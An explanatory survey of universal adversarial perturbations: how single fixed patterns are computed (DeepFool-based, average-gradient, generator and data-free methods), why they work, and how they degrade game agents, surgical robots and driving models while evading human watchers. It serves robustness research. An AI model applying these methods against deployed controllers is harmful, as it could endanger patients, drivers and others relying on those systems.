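# Universal adversarial perturbations and their use against learned control decisions

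## What a universal perturbation is and why it matters for control

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered slightly to change the model's output. To a person, it looks much the same as the original. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) credits two research groups with independently finding, in 2013, an effective way to make such inputs for neural networks. The method follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output fastest.

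A universal adversarial perturbation is a single fixed change that makes a model produce a wrong output for most of the inputs to which an attacker adds it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that such changes exist for image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture. Researchers have since extended the idea to models that choose actions, such as those that play video games, allocate radio power or move a robot arm. A wrong action changes the situation the model faces next, so its damage is harder to predict than that of a wrong label.

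### The definition

*UniAda* (2026), a study of attacks on driving software, gives two examples of an ordinary adversarial change, which needs to work on only one image. A faint pattern added to a photograph of a dog switches a classifier's label from "Labrador retriever", at 41.82% confidence, to "Saluki", at 27.46%. A similar pattern added to a road scene changes a network's predicted steering angle from 0.1° to 21°.

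The universal kind has to work on a whole population of inputs. Write x for an input, k(x) for the model's decision on it, v for the perturbation and μ for the distribution from which inputs come, such as natural photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues require two things of v:

1. It is small: ‖v‖ ≤ ε.
2. It usually works: the probability that k(x + v) ≠ k(x), for x drawn from μ, is at least 1 − δ.

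The number ε is the perturbation budget, and δ is the largest share of inputs that the attacker is willing to leave unaffected. If δ = 0.2, the decision must change on at least 80% of inputs. The fooling rate of v is the share of inputs on which it changes the decision.

The second condition compares the model's output on the perturbed picture with its output on the original, not with the correct answer. A picture therefore still counts as fooled if the model originally got it wrong and the perturbation corrects the error. The condition also ties v to a particular image distribution μ, and a perturbation that works on daylight road scenes may do little at night. When the output is a number, such as a steering angle, almost any perturbation changes it slightly, so a useful definition requires a change larger than a stated threshold.

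An attacker may also want the model to give one particular output. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) calls a perturbation made for this purpose "targeted" and measures its success by the share of inputs on which the model gives that output.

The size of a perturbation, written ‖v‖, has two common measures. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an input of four numbers, the perturbation (3, −3, 3, −3) has a largest change of 3 and a length of √36 = 6. The perturbation (6, 0, 0, 0) has the same length, but its largest change is 6. A limit of 4 on the largest change therefore allows the spread-out perturbation but not the concentrated one, while a limit of 6 on length allows both.

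For photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set the budget at 10 for the largest change and at 2,000 for length. The corresponding averages for an image are about 250 and 50,000, so each budget is roughly 4% of the average. The two budgets are still not interchangeable, because changing each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image by 10 gives a length of about 3,880, nearly twice the length budget. Many papers also rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 and write the budget of 10 as 10/255. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking both the measure and the scale.

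### Noise, patches and backdoors

Random noise within the same budget is far less effective. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation of length 2,000 changed the label that the image classifier CaffeNet gave to 85% of images, while random vectors of that length changed it for 10%. They estimated that a random vector would need a length of about 20,000 to change the label on most images. Computing v in advance over a sample of typical inputs gives the attacker a good direction.

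An input-specific perturbation also has a good direction, but only for one input. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, and stronger methods take many small steps. Both need a new calculation for each input. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the amount of computation this takes at scale as the reason for wanting a universal perturbation.

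An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to a limited area of the scene, where the pixels can take any value. NIST gives the example of black and white stickers on a road sign that caused a classifier to misread the sign. An attacker can put up a sticker without access to the camera's data stream, which is generally needed to make a faint change to every pixel. However, *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), on hijacking robots, uses "patch" for a perturbation bounded by ε.

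A universal perturbation and a backdoor can look similar from outside, since both are fixed patterns that trigger wrong outputs, but only the backdoor requires tampering with training. The attacker slips examples that carry the pattern into the training data and later adds the same pattern to a live input. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

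### What the attacker has to know

With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can therefore compute gradients directly. With grey-box access, the attacker knows the model's type and architecture but not its weights. (NIST uses the term more loosely, for anything between full knowledge and almost none.) With black-box access, the attacker knows none of these but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs.

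NIST justifies assuming white-box access as a way to test a system against the worst case, and the assumption has become more realistic as more developers publish their model weights. An attacker without the weights can still train a surrogate model to stand in for the target, compute the perturbation on it, and add the result to the target's inputs. If the perturbation also works on the target, it is said to transfer. Much of the practical threat depends on how often this happens, which is an empirical question.

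Even an attacker who knows the model must be able to alter its inputs. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for instance, assumes an attacker who can change the video sent over a network to a surgical robot but cannot send commands to the robot or modify its controller.

### The control loop

An image classifier handles each picture separately, whereas a learned controller's actions change its surroundings and therefore what it observes next. The function that maps each observation to an action is called the policy. A policy's fooling rate is the share of observations for which the perturbation changes the chosen action.

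Many controllers learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program receives a numerical reward after each action and training adjusts the policy to collect more of it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines the quantity the policy maximises as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1, this is the total reward in one episode, such as one game. That total is called the return, and an attack's damage is usually measured by how much the return falls.

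Robots that learn by copying human demonstrations often have no reward to add up, so researchers report the task success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task. Physical trials are slow, so samples tend to be small. Jin and colleagues ran ten attempts per condition, so a single chance success raises the rate by ten percentage points.

A perturbation of the observation leaves the surroundings alone. As Schott and colleagues point out, it affects the rest of the episode only if it changes what the policy does at that step. (A controller with memory is a partial exception, because a corrupted observation can linger in its internal state and affect a later choice.)

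### Why the fooling rate does not measure damage

In a bat-and-ball video game of 1,000 steps, the ball might be near the player's bat on only ten. A perturbation that changes the action on 900 of the other steps has a fooling rate of 90%, but the return is unchanged if the bat still gets back in time for each ball. If a perturbation instead changes the action on just the ten steps that matter, the player loses every point, although the fooling rate is only 1%. Real cases are less clear-cut, but Schott and colleagues describe several attacks that exploit this difference by staying idle until the policy reaches a decisive moment. They also note that an attack that alters the surroundings to affect only momentary decisions tends to produce an agent that wavers between left and right but otherwise behaves as before.

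In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent that acts through a learned internal model of its surroundings, using several methods at the same budget of 24/255. For each method, they measured the loss of reward and the shift in the agent's action probabilities, expressed as Kullback–Leibler divergence. Like the fooling rate, this divergence measures changes in decisions and ignores their consequences. On a simulated walking task, two attacks that recomputed the perturbation at every frame produced almost identical shifts, 0.753 and 0.775, but one reduced the agent's reward by 2% and the other by 19%. The attack with the largest shift, 1.35, reduced reward by 17%, while a fixed universal pattern with a shift of 1.00 reduced it by 23%.

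Each figure averages only five episodes, so the gap between 17% and 23% is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between 2% and 19% is less likely to be due to chance. On the video game Pong, the order was reversed, and the fixed pattern shifted the action probabilities more than the large-shift attack but did slightly less harm. A high fooling rate is evidence that an attacker can influence the controller's decisions. To find out how much harm that does, someone has to run the control loop and measure return or task success.

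### Errors that add up, and errors that feedback removes

One reason to worry about a fixed perturbation in particular is that it might push a system in the same direction at every step. Suppose a system should stay at position 0, and nothing corrects it. An error of +0.1 at each step displaces it by 100 × 0.1 = 10 after 100 steps. If each error is instead +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, independently of the others, most of the errors cancel. The average squared error per step is 0.01, and these averages add across independent steps, so the typical displacement after 100 steps is √(100 × 0.01) = 1. Errors of the same size therefore displace the system ten times as far when they all have the same sign, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of steps.

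Most controllers, however, correct themselves. Suppose the controller measures its displacement at each step and removes a fifth of it before the next error of +0.1 arrives. The displacement then grows only until a fifth of it equals 0.1, so it levels off at 0.5 instead of reaching 10. A controller that also acts on a running sum of past displacements can bring the displacement caused by a constant error down to zero.

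This reassurance depends on accurate measurements, which an attack on observations corrupts. If the perturbation makes the position read 0.5 too high, the controller will move the system until the reading is zero and hold it there, at a true position of −0.5. Feedback also can't repair a mistake that ends the task. Jin and colleagues found suturing more vulnerable than picking up pieces of foam, because a small error in direction can misalign the needle or snap it.

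A constant v also may well not produce a constant error in the action, since the policy's response to x + v depends on x. When Jin and colleagues computed a fixed perturbation to push one joint of a surgical robot in a chosen direction, the joint's average movement in suturing shifted by 0.1% or less. Success nonetheless fell from between 50% and 70% to between 0% and 30%, depending on the policy, so the failures did not come from the steady push the attack was designed to produce. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* describes what a single stored perturbation can do as an "open-loop departure" from the trained behaviour, meaning that it sends the robot off course but cannot react to where the robot goes. Jin and colleagues suggest that fixed perturbations are also limited because the attacker computes v on observations from normal operation, and a robot that has gone off course soon produces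 observations unlike those.

### Why an attacker would accept a weaker attack

Schott and colleagues judge universal perturbations less effective than input-specific ones because they are not fitted to the current observation. The walking result above shows that they are not always less effective. Universal perturbations are also faster to apply, since the attacker computes v beforehand and only has to calculate x + v at run time.

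Speed matters more in an attack on a controller than in one on a classifier working through stored photographs, because the controller's next observation arrives whether or not the attacker has finished with the last one. Against one of the surgical policies, Jin and colleagues needed about five seconds per image for an input-specific perturbation and a tenth of a millisecond for the fixed one. The delay can also give the attack away. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings of the robot and pressed a key when something looked wrong. On average, they took 1.8 seconds to notice the input-specific attack, which visibly slowed the video, and 6.3 seconds to notice the fixed one.

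Because the fixed perturbation v does not depend on x, the attacker can also add it without reading the current observation. In an input-specific attack, the attacker has to intercept each observation, compute a perturbation for it and pass the altered version along in time.

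## Computing one perturbation over a dataset of images

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published the first method for computing a universal perturbation. They tested it on six neural networks that classify photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 classes. Their algorithm builds the perturbation v from many input-specific perturbations, which it finds with an earlier method, DeepFool.

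### The smallest change to one input

When there are only two labels, a classifier amounts to a score f(x) whose sign decides the label. The inputs whose score is exactly zero form the decision boundary. A linear score has the form f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each number in the input and w·x is the sum of the numbers times their weights. Its boundary is flat, and the shortest way there runs along w. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is therefore

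r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

and its Euclidean length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

Over a short distance, a neural network's score is close to linear, with the gradient in place of w. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the formula to this approximation, moves the input by r, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats until the label changes. The steps often converge on the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02. With more than two labels, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each other label at every step and moves toward the nearest one. It can miss the smallest change because it uses only the local slope.

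FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is cruder. Its single step raises the loss J, the penalty that training tries to make small:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here y is the label of x. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every number in the input moves up or down by exactly ε.

To compare the two methods, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set ε just high enough for FGSM to fool each network on 90% of images. On CaffeNet, the FGSM changes averaged 3.5% of the image's length, against 0.27% for DeepFool. DeepFool took about half a second per image, ten times as long as FGSM. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because DeepFool tries to minimise length, while FGSM used the same ε for every image, even when a smaller step would have fooled the network.

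### From many changes to one

The 2016 algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through the sample one image at a time:

1. If v already changes the label of the image x, go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that gives x + v a different label, and add it to v.
3. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest vector that does not. This is called projection.
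4. At the end of each pass over the sample, compute the fooling rate. Stop if it has reached the target, 1 − δ, and otherwise make another pass.

Projection shortens v and keeps its direction if the limit is on length, and clips each number in v to between −ε and ε if the limit is on the largest change. DeepFool's step is the shortest in both cases.

The algorithm returns a v that meets the target but may not be the smallest that does. The result also depends on the order of the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the sample five ways for the network GoogLeNet and got five perturbations that had similar textures but were nearly orthogonal as vectors.

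### A worked example with three points

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, a and b, and its label is the sign of 3a + 4b − 5. Then w = (3, 4), which has length 5. The sample contains B = (2, 1), A = (3, 1) and C = (0, 0), in that order, with scores of 5, 8 and −5. The perturbation can have a length of at most 1.2. To keep the numbers round, the example omits DeepFool's extra 2% and counts a point that lands on the boundary as having crossed it.

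**Point B.** The smallest change is −(5/25)(3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8). Its length is 1, so it fits the budget and becomes v.

A + v is (2.4, 0.2), with a score of 3, so A's label has not changed. The extra change is −(3/25)(3, 4) = (−0.36, −0.48), which brings v to (−0.96, −1.28). This would take both A and B across the boundary, but its length is 1.6, which exceeds the limit of 1.2. Projection multiplies it by 1.2/1.6 to give v = (−0.72, −0.96), which lowers every original score by 6. B's score falls to −1, which flips its label, while A's falls to 2, which does not, and C's falls to −11.

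Point C is now further from the boundary than when it started. To reach the boundary, it needs an extra change of (11/25)(3, 4) = (1.32, 1.76), which turns v into (0.6, 0.8). But this puts B back on its original side, with a score of 10.

The second pass begins by reversing the step for C, returns to (−0.6, −0.8) and repeats the first pass. If the target fooling rate is above one third, the algorithm never stops. A larger budget does not help. With ε = 2, v briefly flips A and B together before the step for C undoes both flips.

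(FGSM would treat B differently. It moves both coordinates by the same amount and reaches the boundary with a step of about (−0.71, −0.71). This is slightly longer than DeepFool's step, at 1.01 against 1, but its largest single change is smaller, at 0.71 against 0.8.)

No algorithm could avoid the trouble with C, because no fixed shift can flip points on both sides of one linear boundary. Adding a fixed v = (v₁, v₂) changes the score of every x by the same amount, 3v₁ + 4v₂. This change must be negative to flip a positive point and positive to flip a negative one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) note in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that a fixed vector can therefore fool a linear two-class classifier on at most half of the inputs if the two classes are equally common.

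If a linear controller chooses between two actions, such as braking and not braking, a fixed perturbation can push all its decisions towards one action but can't swap the two. The fooling rate therefore can't exceed the share of observations for which the controller would have chosen the other action. If a car brakes 5% of the time, a perturbation that suppresses braking has a fooling rate of at most 5%, while one that forces braking could reach 95%, even though suppressing braking might well do more harm.

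The limit is only a guide for neural networks, because their boundaries are curved and a single shift can cross different parts of a curved boundary in opposite directions. Attackers often want only one kind of error anyway. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) reports an attack on a detector that sorts pictures into real and AI-generated. One fixed perturbation, confined to a band of the picture, made the detector accept about 35% of the fakes as real, fewer than when the attack computed a new change for each picture. The detector still rated a random fake as more likely to be AI-generated than a random real picture about 92% of the time, so it could still tell them apart, but the scores of many fakes had moved past the threshold.

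With more labels, a single perturbation can change the label of a larger share of images. Suppose a linear classifier computes a score for each label k using weights wₖ. Adding v changes that score by wₖ·v, whatever the image. The label with the largest wₖ·v gains on all the others, so a large enough v will give nearly every image that label. With 1,000 equally common labels, only the 0.1% of images that already had this label would keep theirs.

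### Fooling rates on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation on 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class. They then added it to 50,000 images that the algorithm had not used, with these fooling rates:

| Network | Length at most 2,000 | Largest change at most 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
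| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The rates on the 10,000 images differ from these by at most 2.4 percentage points, so v was barely overfitted to those images. Different networks appear most vulnerable depending on how the size of the perturbation is measured. VGG-16 has the highest fooling rate under the limit on length but the second lowest under the limit on the largest change.

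A much smaller sample still gives a usable perturbation. With 500 images, the fooling rate on unseen images was above 30% for GoogLeNet, although the algorithm had not seen a single example of at least half of the classes. (The perturbations also worked in part on networks other than the one they came from, and retraining on perturbed images gave only limited protection.)

A few labels dominated among the wrong answers. For GoogLeNet, the researchers drew an arrow from each label to the label that most of its images received after the perturbation. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within a cluster most of them led to the same label. The algorithm doesn't target any particular label, but the linear calculation above suggests why a few dominate, since a fixed shift favours the same labels on every image. The researchers make a related guess that these dominant labels occupy large regions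 of the space of images.

The method is slow. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per image on GoogLeNet with a cheap graphics card of the time, so a pass over 10,000 images would take more than two hours if every image required a new step.

### Following the average gradient

The method is inefficient partly because it handles the images one by one, and the best step for one image can undo the progress on another, as happened with C in the example. A 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a fix by Dai and Shu, which chooses an extra change that points in a similar direction to the previous one, rather than the smallest extra change. This raised the fooling rate by 9%.

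A simpler approach gives up on DeepFool and treats v as something to train. Let g(x, v) be the network's loss on x + v. The attacker looks for the v within the budget that makes the average of g over the sample as large as possible, and improves it step by step:

v ← Π( v + η · (1/N) Σ ∇ᵥ g(xᵢ, v) )

The sum runs over N inputs, η is the step size, and Π projects the perturbation back to within the budget. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) uses this form of the rule to attack neural networks that recover messages from noisy signals.

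In the three-point example, let the loss be how far a point's score has moved towards the wrong side. A and B each pull v along −(3, 4), and C pulls it along (3, 4). The average pull is −(3, 4)/3, so v moves in that direction until it reaches the budget at (−0.72, −0.96). With a budget of 1.6, v would flip both A and B and stay there, because their combined pull is stronger than C's.

The usual loss for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, has no upper limit. In a batch of ten images, raising the loss by 20 on one image raises the average as much as raising it by 2 on all ten, but fools only that one image. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) therefore caps the loss on each image, so that an image the perturbation has already fooled stops influencing v. Its method produces universal perturbations much faster than earlier methods.

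Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) use a similar cap in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. Their loss compares the network's score for the correct label with its highest score for any other label, and an image no longer counts once the wrong label leads by a set margin. In their main experiments, they made 1,000 updates, each using the average gradient over 32 randomly chosen images. With the largest change limited to 10, as in 2016, the fooling rate rose from 78.3% to 94.3% on VGG-16 and from 78.9% to 88.9% on GoogLeNet, so the original figures understated how vulnerable these networks were.

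### Generator networks, procedural noise and attacks without data

Another group of methods trains a second neural network, the generator, to produce perturbations. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes one method in which the generator receives 100 random numbers and outputs a pattern. The attacker scales the pattern to the budget, adds it to an image and passes the result to the target network. Training adjusts only the generator, so that its patterns fool the target more often. After training, each new set of random numbers gives another universal perturbation.

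A generator trained only to fool the target may produce the same pattern every time. NAG (network for adversary generation) discourages this with a second loss term, which rewards the generator when images carrying different perturbations produce internal responses in the target that lie far apart. The drawback is that the attacker has to build and train an extra model.

Procedural noise needs no training. Graphics programs use it to draw clouds, marble and wood grain, generating each pattern from a formula with a few settings, such as scale and orientation. An attacker can add one of these patterns to a set of images, count how many labels change, adjust the settings and keep the best result. Because the search covers a few numbers instead of one per pixel, it can work without gradients and needs only black-box access.

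Other methods reduce the attacker's need for images. One uses the singular vectors of a hidden layer's derivatives to find the direction in input space that changes the layer's output most. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that this method reached a fooling rate above 60% with just 64 images.

Fast Feature Fool uses no images. It chooses v to make the neurons in every layer respond as strongly as possible. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) explains that this over-saturates the learned features, which misleads the layers that follow. The method needs the network's weights to compute gradients through the layers. A later method, AAA (ask, acquire and attack), first uses the network to synthesise an image typical of each class, then trains a generator on these images.

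The survey by Zhang and colleagues sets the fooling rates side by side, all with white-box access:

| Method | Images used | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm | ImageNet | 78.9% | 78.3% | 84.0% |
| Generator network (NAG) | ImageNet | 90.4% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| Average gradient (2020) | ImageNet | 88.9% | 94.3% | 90.1% |
| Average gradient (2020) | unrelated photographs | 76.8% | 92.2% | 79.9% |
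| AAA | synthetic images | 75.3% | 71.6% | 60.7% |
| Fast Feature Fool | none | 56.4% | 47.1% | not reported |

Using the original training images helps only modestly. Even with unrelated photographs, the average-gradient method outperforms the 2016 algorithm on VGG-16 and comes close to it on the other two networks.

### The geometric explanation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that a single small v works on most photographs because the boundaries near different images face in similar directions. They argued that if these directions were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as random noise that has the same effect. The perturbation they computed was at least ten times shorter.

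They tested this on CaffeNet. For each image in a set, they computed the smallest perturbation r(x), which is perpendicular to the boundary and so gives its normal direction. They scaled these vectors to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. The singular values of a matrix measure how much of its columns lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. For a single linear boundary, all the normals are parallel, and only one singular value is above zero. For random columns, the values decline slowly. For CaffeNet they fell quickly, so most normals lay close to a small subspace, which consists of all combinations of relatively few directions.

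The researchers then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace of the first 100 directions and added it to images they had not used for the matrix. The vector fooled the network on 38% of these images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space.

A random vector of length 2,000 in the 150,528 dimensions of a 224 by 224 colour image moves the image by about 2,000/√150,528 ≈ 5 along any given normal to the decision boundary. If the vector is instead drawn from a 100-dimensional subspace that contains the normal, it moves the image by about 2,000/√100 = 200. The paper's estimate that random noise needs a length of about 20,000 implies a typical distance to the boundary of 20,000/√150,528 ≈ 52. A movement of 200 towards the boundary is therefore more than enough to cross it, but a random vector moves the image away from the boundary half the time. The algorithm succeeds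 around 85% of the time because it chooses a direction rather than drawing one at random.

The explanation also accounts for why small samples suffice. A few hundred images are enough to find the main shared directions, and a perturbation v that lies along them also works on images the attacker has never seen.

Shared normals are only part of the explanation, however. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a bound for flat boundaries. If every input is at distance 1 from its boundary and all the normals lie in a subspace of m dimensions, there is a v no longer than √(e·m)/δ, where e ≈ 2.718, such that either v or −v changes the label of at least 1 − δ of inputs. A linear classifier with 1,000 classes has m = 999. With δ = 0.2, the bound is about 260 times the distance to the boundary, whereas the budget of 2,000 in the ImageNet experiment is only about 39 times the estimated distance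 of 52. For deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes, which makes the bound even looser. The bound also assumes that the attacker can choose between v and −v for each image, which is impossible when adding one fixed pattern to every image.

The curvature of decision boundaries helps explain why one small perturbation can work on most images. Suppose that all inputs with an image's label form a disc of radius 100, and that the image lies 1 unit inside the edge. A step at right angles to the shortest way out leaves the disc after about 14 units, in either direction. If the edge were straight, the same step would never cross it. In the paper's terms, a boundary that bends in around the image like this has positive curvature. The paper proves that if the boundaries near most images have positive curvature along the same set of directions, then a small universal perturbation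 exists, and a random vector from that set is likely to be one. Since a sideways step works with either sign, the attacker no longer has to choose between v and −v.

(This does not remove the limit on two-class decisions. An edge that bends in around the points inside the disc bends away from the points outside it. A fixed v can flip many inputs from both classes only if different stretches of the boundary bend in opposite ways.)

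The same researchers tested the curved model on LeNet, a small network, using CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. They estimated the shared directions of high curvature from 100 images and drew random vectors from them. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images, at a fifth of the length that ordinary random noise needs. The 2016 algorithm achieved a comparable rate but required at least 2,000 images. Vectors from the subspace of shared normals did not reach such high rates. Because the vectors were random rather than optimised, this is strong evidence that the directions of high curvature matter, although the experiment covers one small network.

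Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) added support in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*. They found that images largely share their positively curved directions, which directly implies that universal perturbations exist. According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), they also found that the directions a network relies on for its accuracy are those that make it vulnerable. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) observes that most of the squared length of universal perturbations lies in the shared high-curvature directions. It also cautions that how easy an input is to fool depends on its distance to the boundary, and a curved boundary is not always closer than a flat one.

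In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary was close to each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a step of length 0.25 in the direction where the boundary was closest cut a normally trained network's accuracy to 1.9%. The same step in the tenth-closest direction cut it to 10.5%. An image therefore has many directions in which a small step can change its classification, which makes it easier to see how thousands of images could nearly share one.

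Paiton and colleagues' curvature measurements suggest the opposite. Every boundary point they measured had positive curvature in some directions and negative in others, but for normally trained networks the average tended to be negative. They also dispute the earlier mathematics. They tested a curvature formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, which summarises most of the earlier work, on spheres, whose curvature is known. On a ten-dimensional sphere with a true curvature of 1, the formula's average error was about 150. They allow that the earlier studies may have computed correct values for the particular cases those studies examined.

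This weakens the earlier curvature figures more than it weakens the explanation. For each image separately, Paiton and colleagues chose the directions in which the boundary was nearest, while the 2017 analysis looked for directions that many images share. A boundary can curve away from an image on average and still bend in around it along a few shared directions. The fooling rate of nearly 85% also stands whether or not the formula used to find those directions measures true curvature. It is still uncertain whether those directions work because of curvature.

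### The perturbation as a dominant feature

Zhang and colleagues (2020) offered a different explanation, based on what the network responds to. They compared the scores that a network gives to all its labels for the image alone, for the perturbation alone, and for the two added together. They measured the similarity between these lists of scores by correlation, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

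They first checked the measure on pairs of ordinary photographs, adding one to the other and passing the sum to VGG-19. For 445 of 1,000 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs. In 96% of these cases, it was the photograph with the higher correlation.

They then computed a universal perturbation that pushes images towards the label "sea lion". The network's scores for a perturbed photograph had almost no correlation with its scores for the original, and correlated more strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone. A person barely notices the perturbation, but the network responded almost as if it were the picture and the photograph were noise. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the photograph, but less strongly. By contrast, when the perturbation was input-specific, the network's response still resembled its response to the original photograph,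 even though the label was wrong. The paper's main figures show these results for one randomly chosen photograph, and a supplement gives further cases.

Nearly any set of real photographs seems to work for computing v. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted perturbations for eight labels on three photograph collections unrelated to the ImageNet classification task, and found only a marginal loss compared with using ImageNet itself. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the photographs do not act only as noise. They seem to provide a realistic background that v must be optimized to stand out against.

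Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the same effect inside the network. They measured the entropy of each layer's activity, which is low when a few neurons account for most of the activity and high when many neurons contribute about equally. In the early layers, perturbed and clean images had similar entropy. In the middle layers, some perturbed images had lower entropy than the clean ones. In the deepest layers, the perturbed images' entropy was clearly lower, and close to that of the perturbation on its own. They saw similar patterns in seven networks trained on five datasets.

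This fits the idea that a few strong features dominate the decision. The test is not entirely independent, though, because Sun and colleagues generated their perturbations with the 2020 method of Zhang and colleagues and aimed each at a chosen label. A method that searches for a pattern the network strongly associates with one label will tend to find a dominant feature. It is less clear whether the untargeted perturbations of 2016 behave the same way, especially as Zhang and colleagues found weaker dominance without a target.

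The feature explanation must also account for how such a faint pattern can outweigh a whole photograph. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to frequency. Image classifiers are highly sensitive to fine, rapidly varying detail that people tend to overlook, so a pattern made of such detail can strongly affect the network and still be hard to see.

The two explanations are compatible, since a shared direction in which labels change easily could also be a direction along which the network detects a feature. But they have different implications for what an attacker needs. If the geometric explanation is right, the attacker has to estimate how the decision boundaries lie near typical inputs, so the sample images should resemble those the target will receive. If the feature explanation is right, the useful information is mostly in the network's weights, and the sample only has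 to provide a plausible background. For targeted perturbations of ImageNet classifiers, the results with unrelated photographs favour the feature explanation.

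## Game-playing agents and simulated walking robots

The first attacks on learned controllers used input-specific perturbations. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang and colleagues applied FGSM to agents trained to play four Atari games. In one example, the perturbation made a Pong agent miss the ball and lose the point. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021, revised 2022), Tekgul, Wang and colleagues tested whether a perturbation computed in advance could do similar damage during a game. This was an early systematic test of universal perturbations on reinforcement learning agents, and it covered nine game-playing agents and two simulated walking robots.

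### The agents and their inputs

The three games were Pong, Breakout and Freeway. In Pong, the first player to reach 21 points wins, and the return is the difference in points, from −21 to 21. Breakout is a bat-and-ball game in which the ball knocks out bricks, and in Freeway the player guides a chicken across a busy road. For each game, the researchers trained one agent with each of three algorithms:

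- **DQN** (deep Q-network) estimates how much future reward each possible action would bring. This estimate is the action's Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest one.
- **A2C** (advantage actor-critic) trains an actor, which chooses the action, and a critic, which estimates how much reward the current situation will lead to.
- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) also trains an actor and a critic, but keeps each new version of the policy close to the previous one.

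A single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so the agents receive four frames at a time. Each frame is 84 by 84 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1, so the input is a stack of 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. The agent chooses an action and repeats it until the next stack is ready.

For the games, Tekgul and colleagues changed no pixel by more than 0.01. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, that is about 2.6 grey levels, roughly a quarter of the limit of 10 in the ImageNet experiments. They added the perturbation after the software had shrunk each frame and converted it to grey. An attacker who could only alter the original colour video would need a perturbation that survived both steps.

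### From labels to actions

Two of the three attacks adapt the 2016 algorithm for images, with the agent's preferred action taking the place of the label:

1. The attacker copies the agent's weights and records the inputs from one game.
2. The attacker discards the inputs for which the choice of action matters little.
3. The attacker runs the 2016 algorithm, with its DeepFool steps, on the rest. The search stops when v changes the action on 95% of the inputs or when it reaches a set number of passes.

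The second step addresses a weakness of the fooling rate in control tasks, which is that most changed actions may be harmless. To measure how much the choice of action matters for an input, the attacker converts the input's Q-values into positive shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for better actions, and computes their variance. When the ball is close to the bat, the shares for three actions might be 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, with a variance of about 0.21. When the ball is far away, they might be 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, with a variance close to zero. The attacker keeps the inputs whose variance is at least the average for the recording. Because the selection relies on the agent's own estimates, it misses any moment whose importance the agent has failed to learn.

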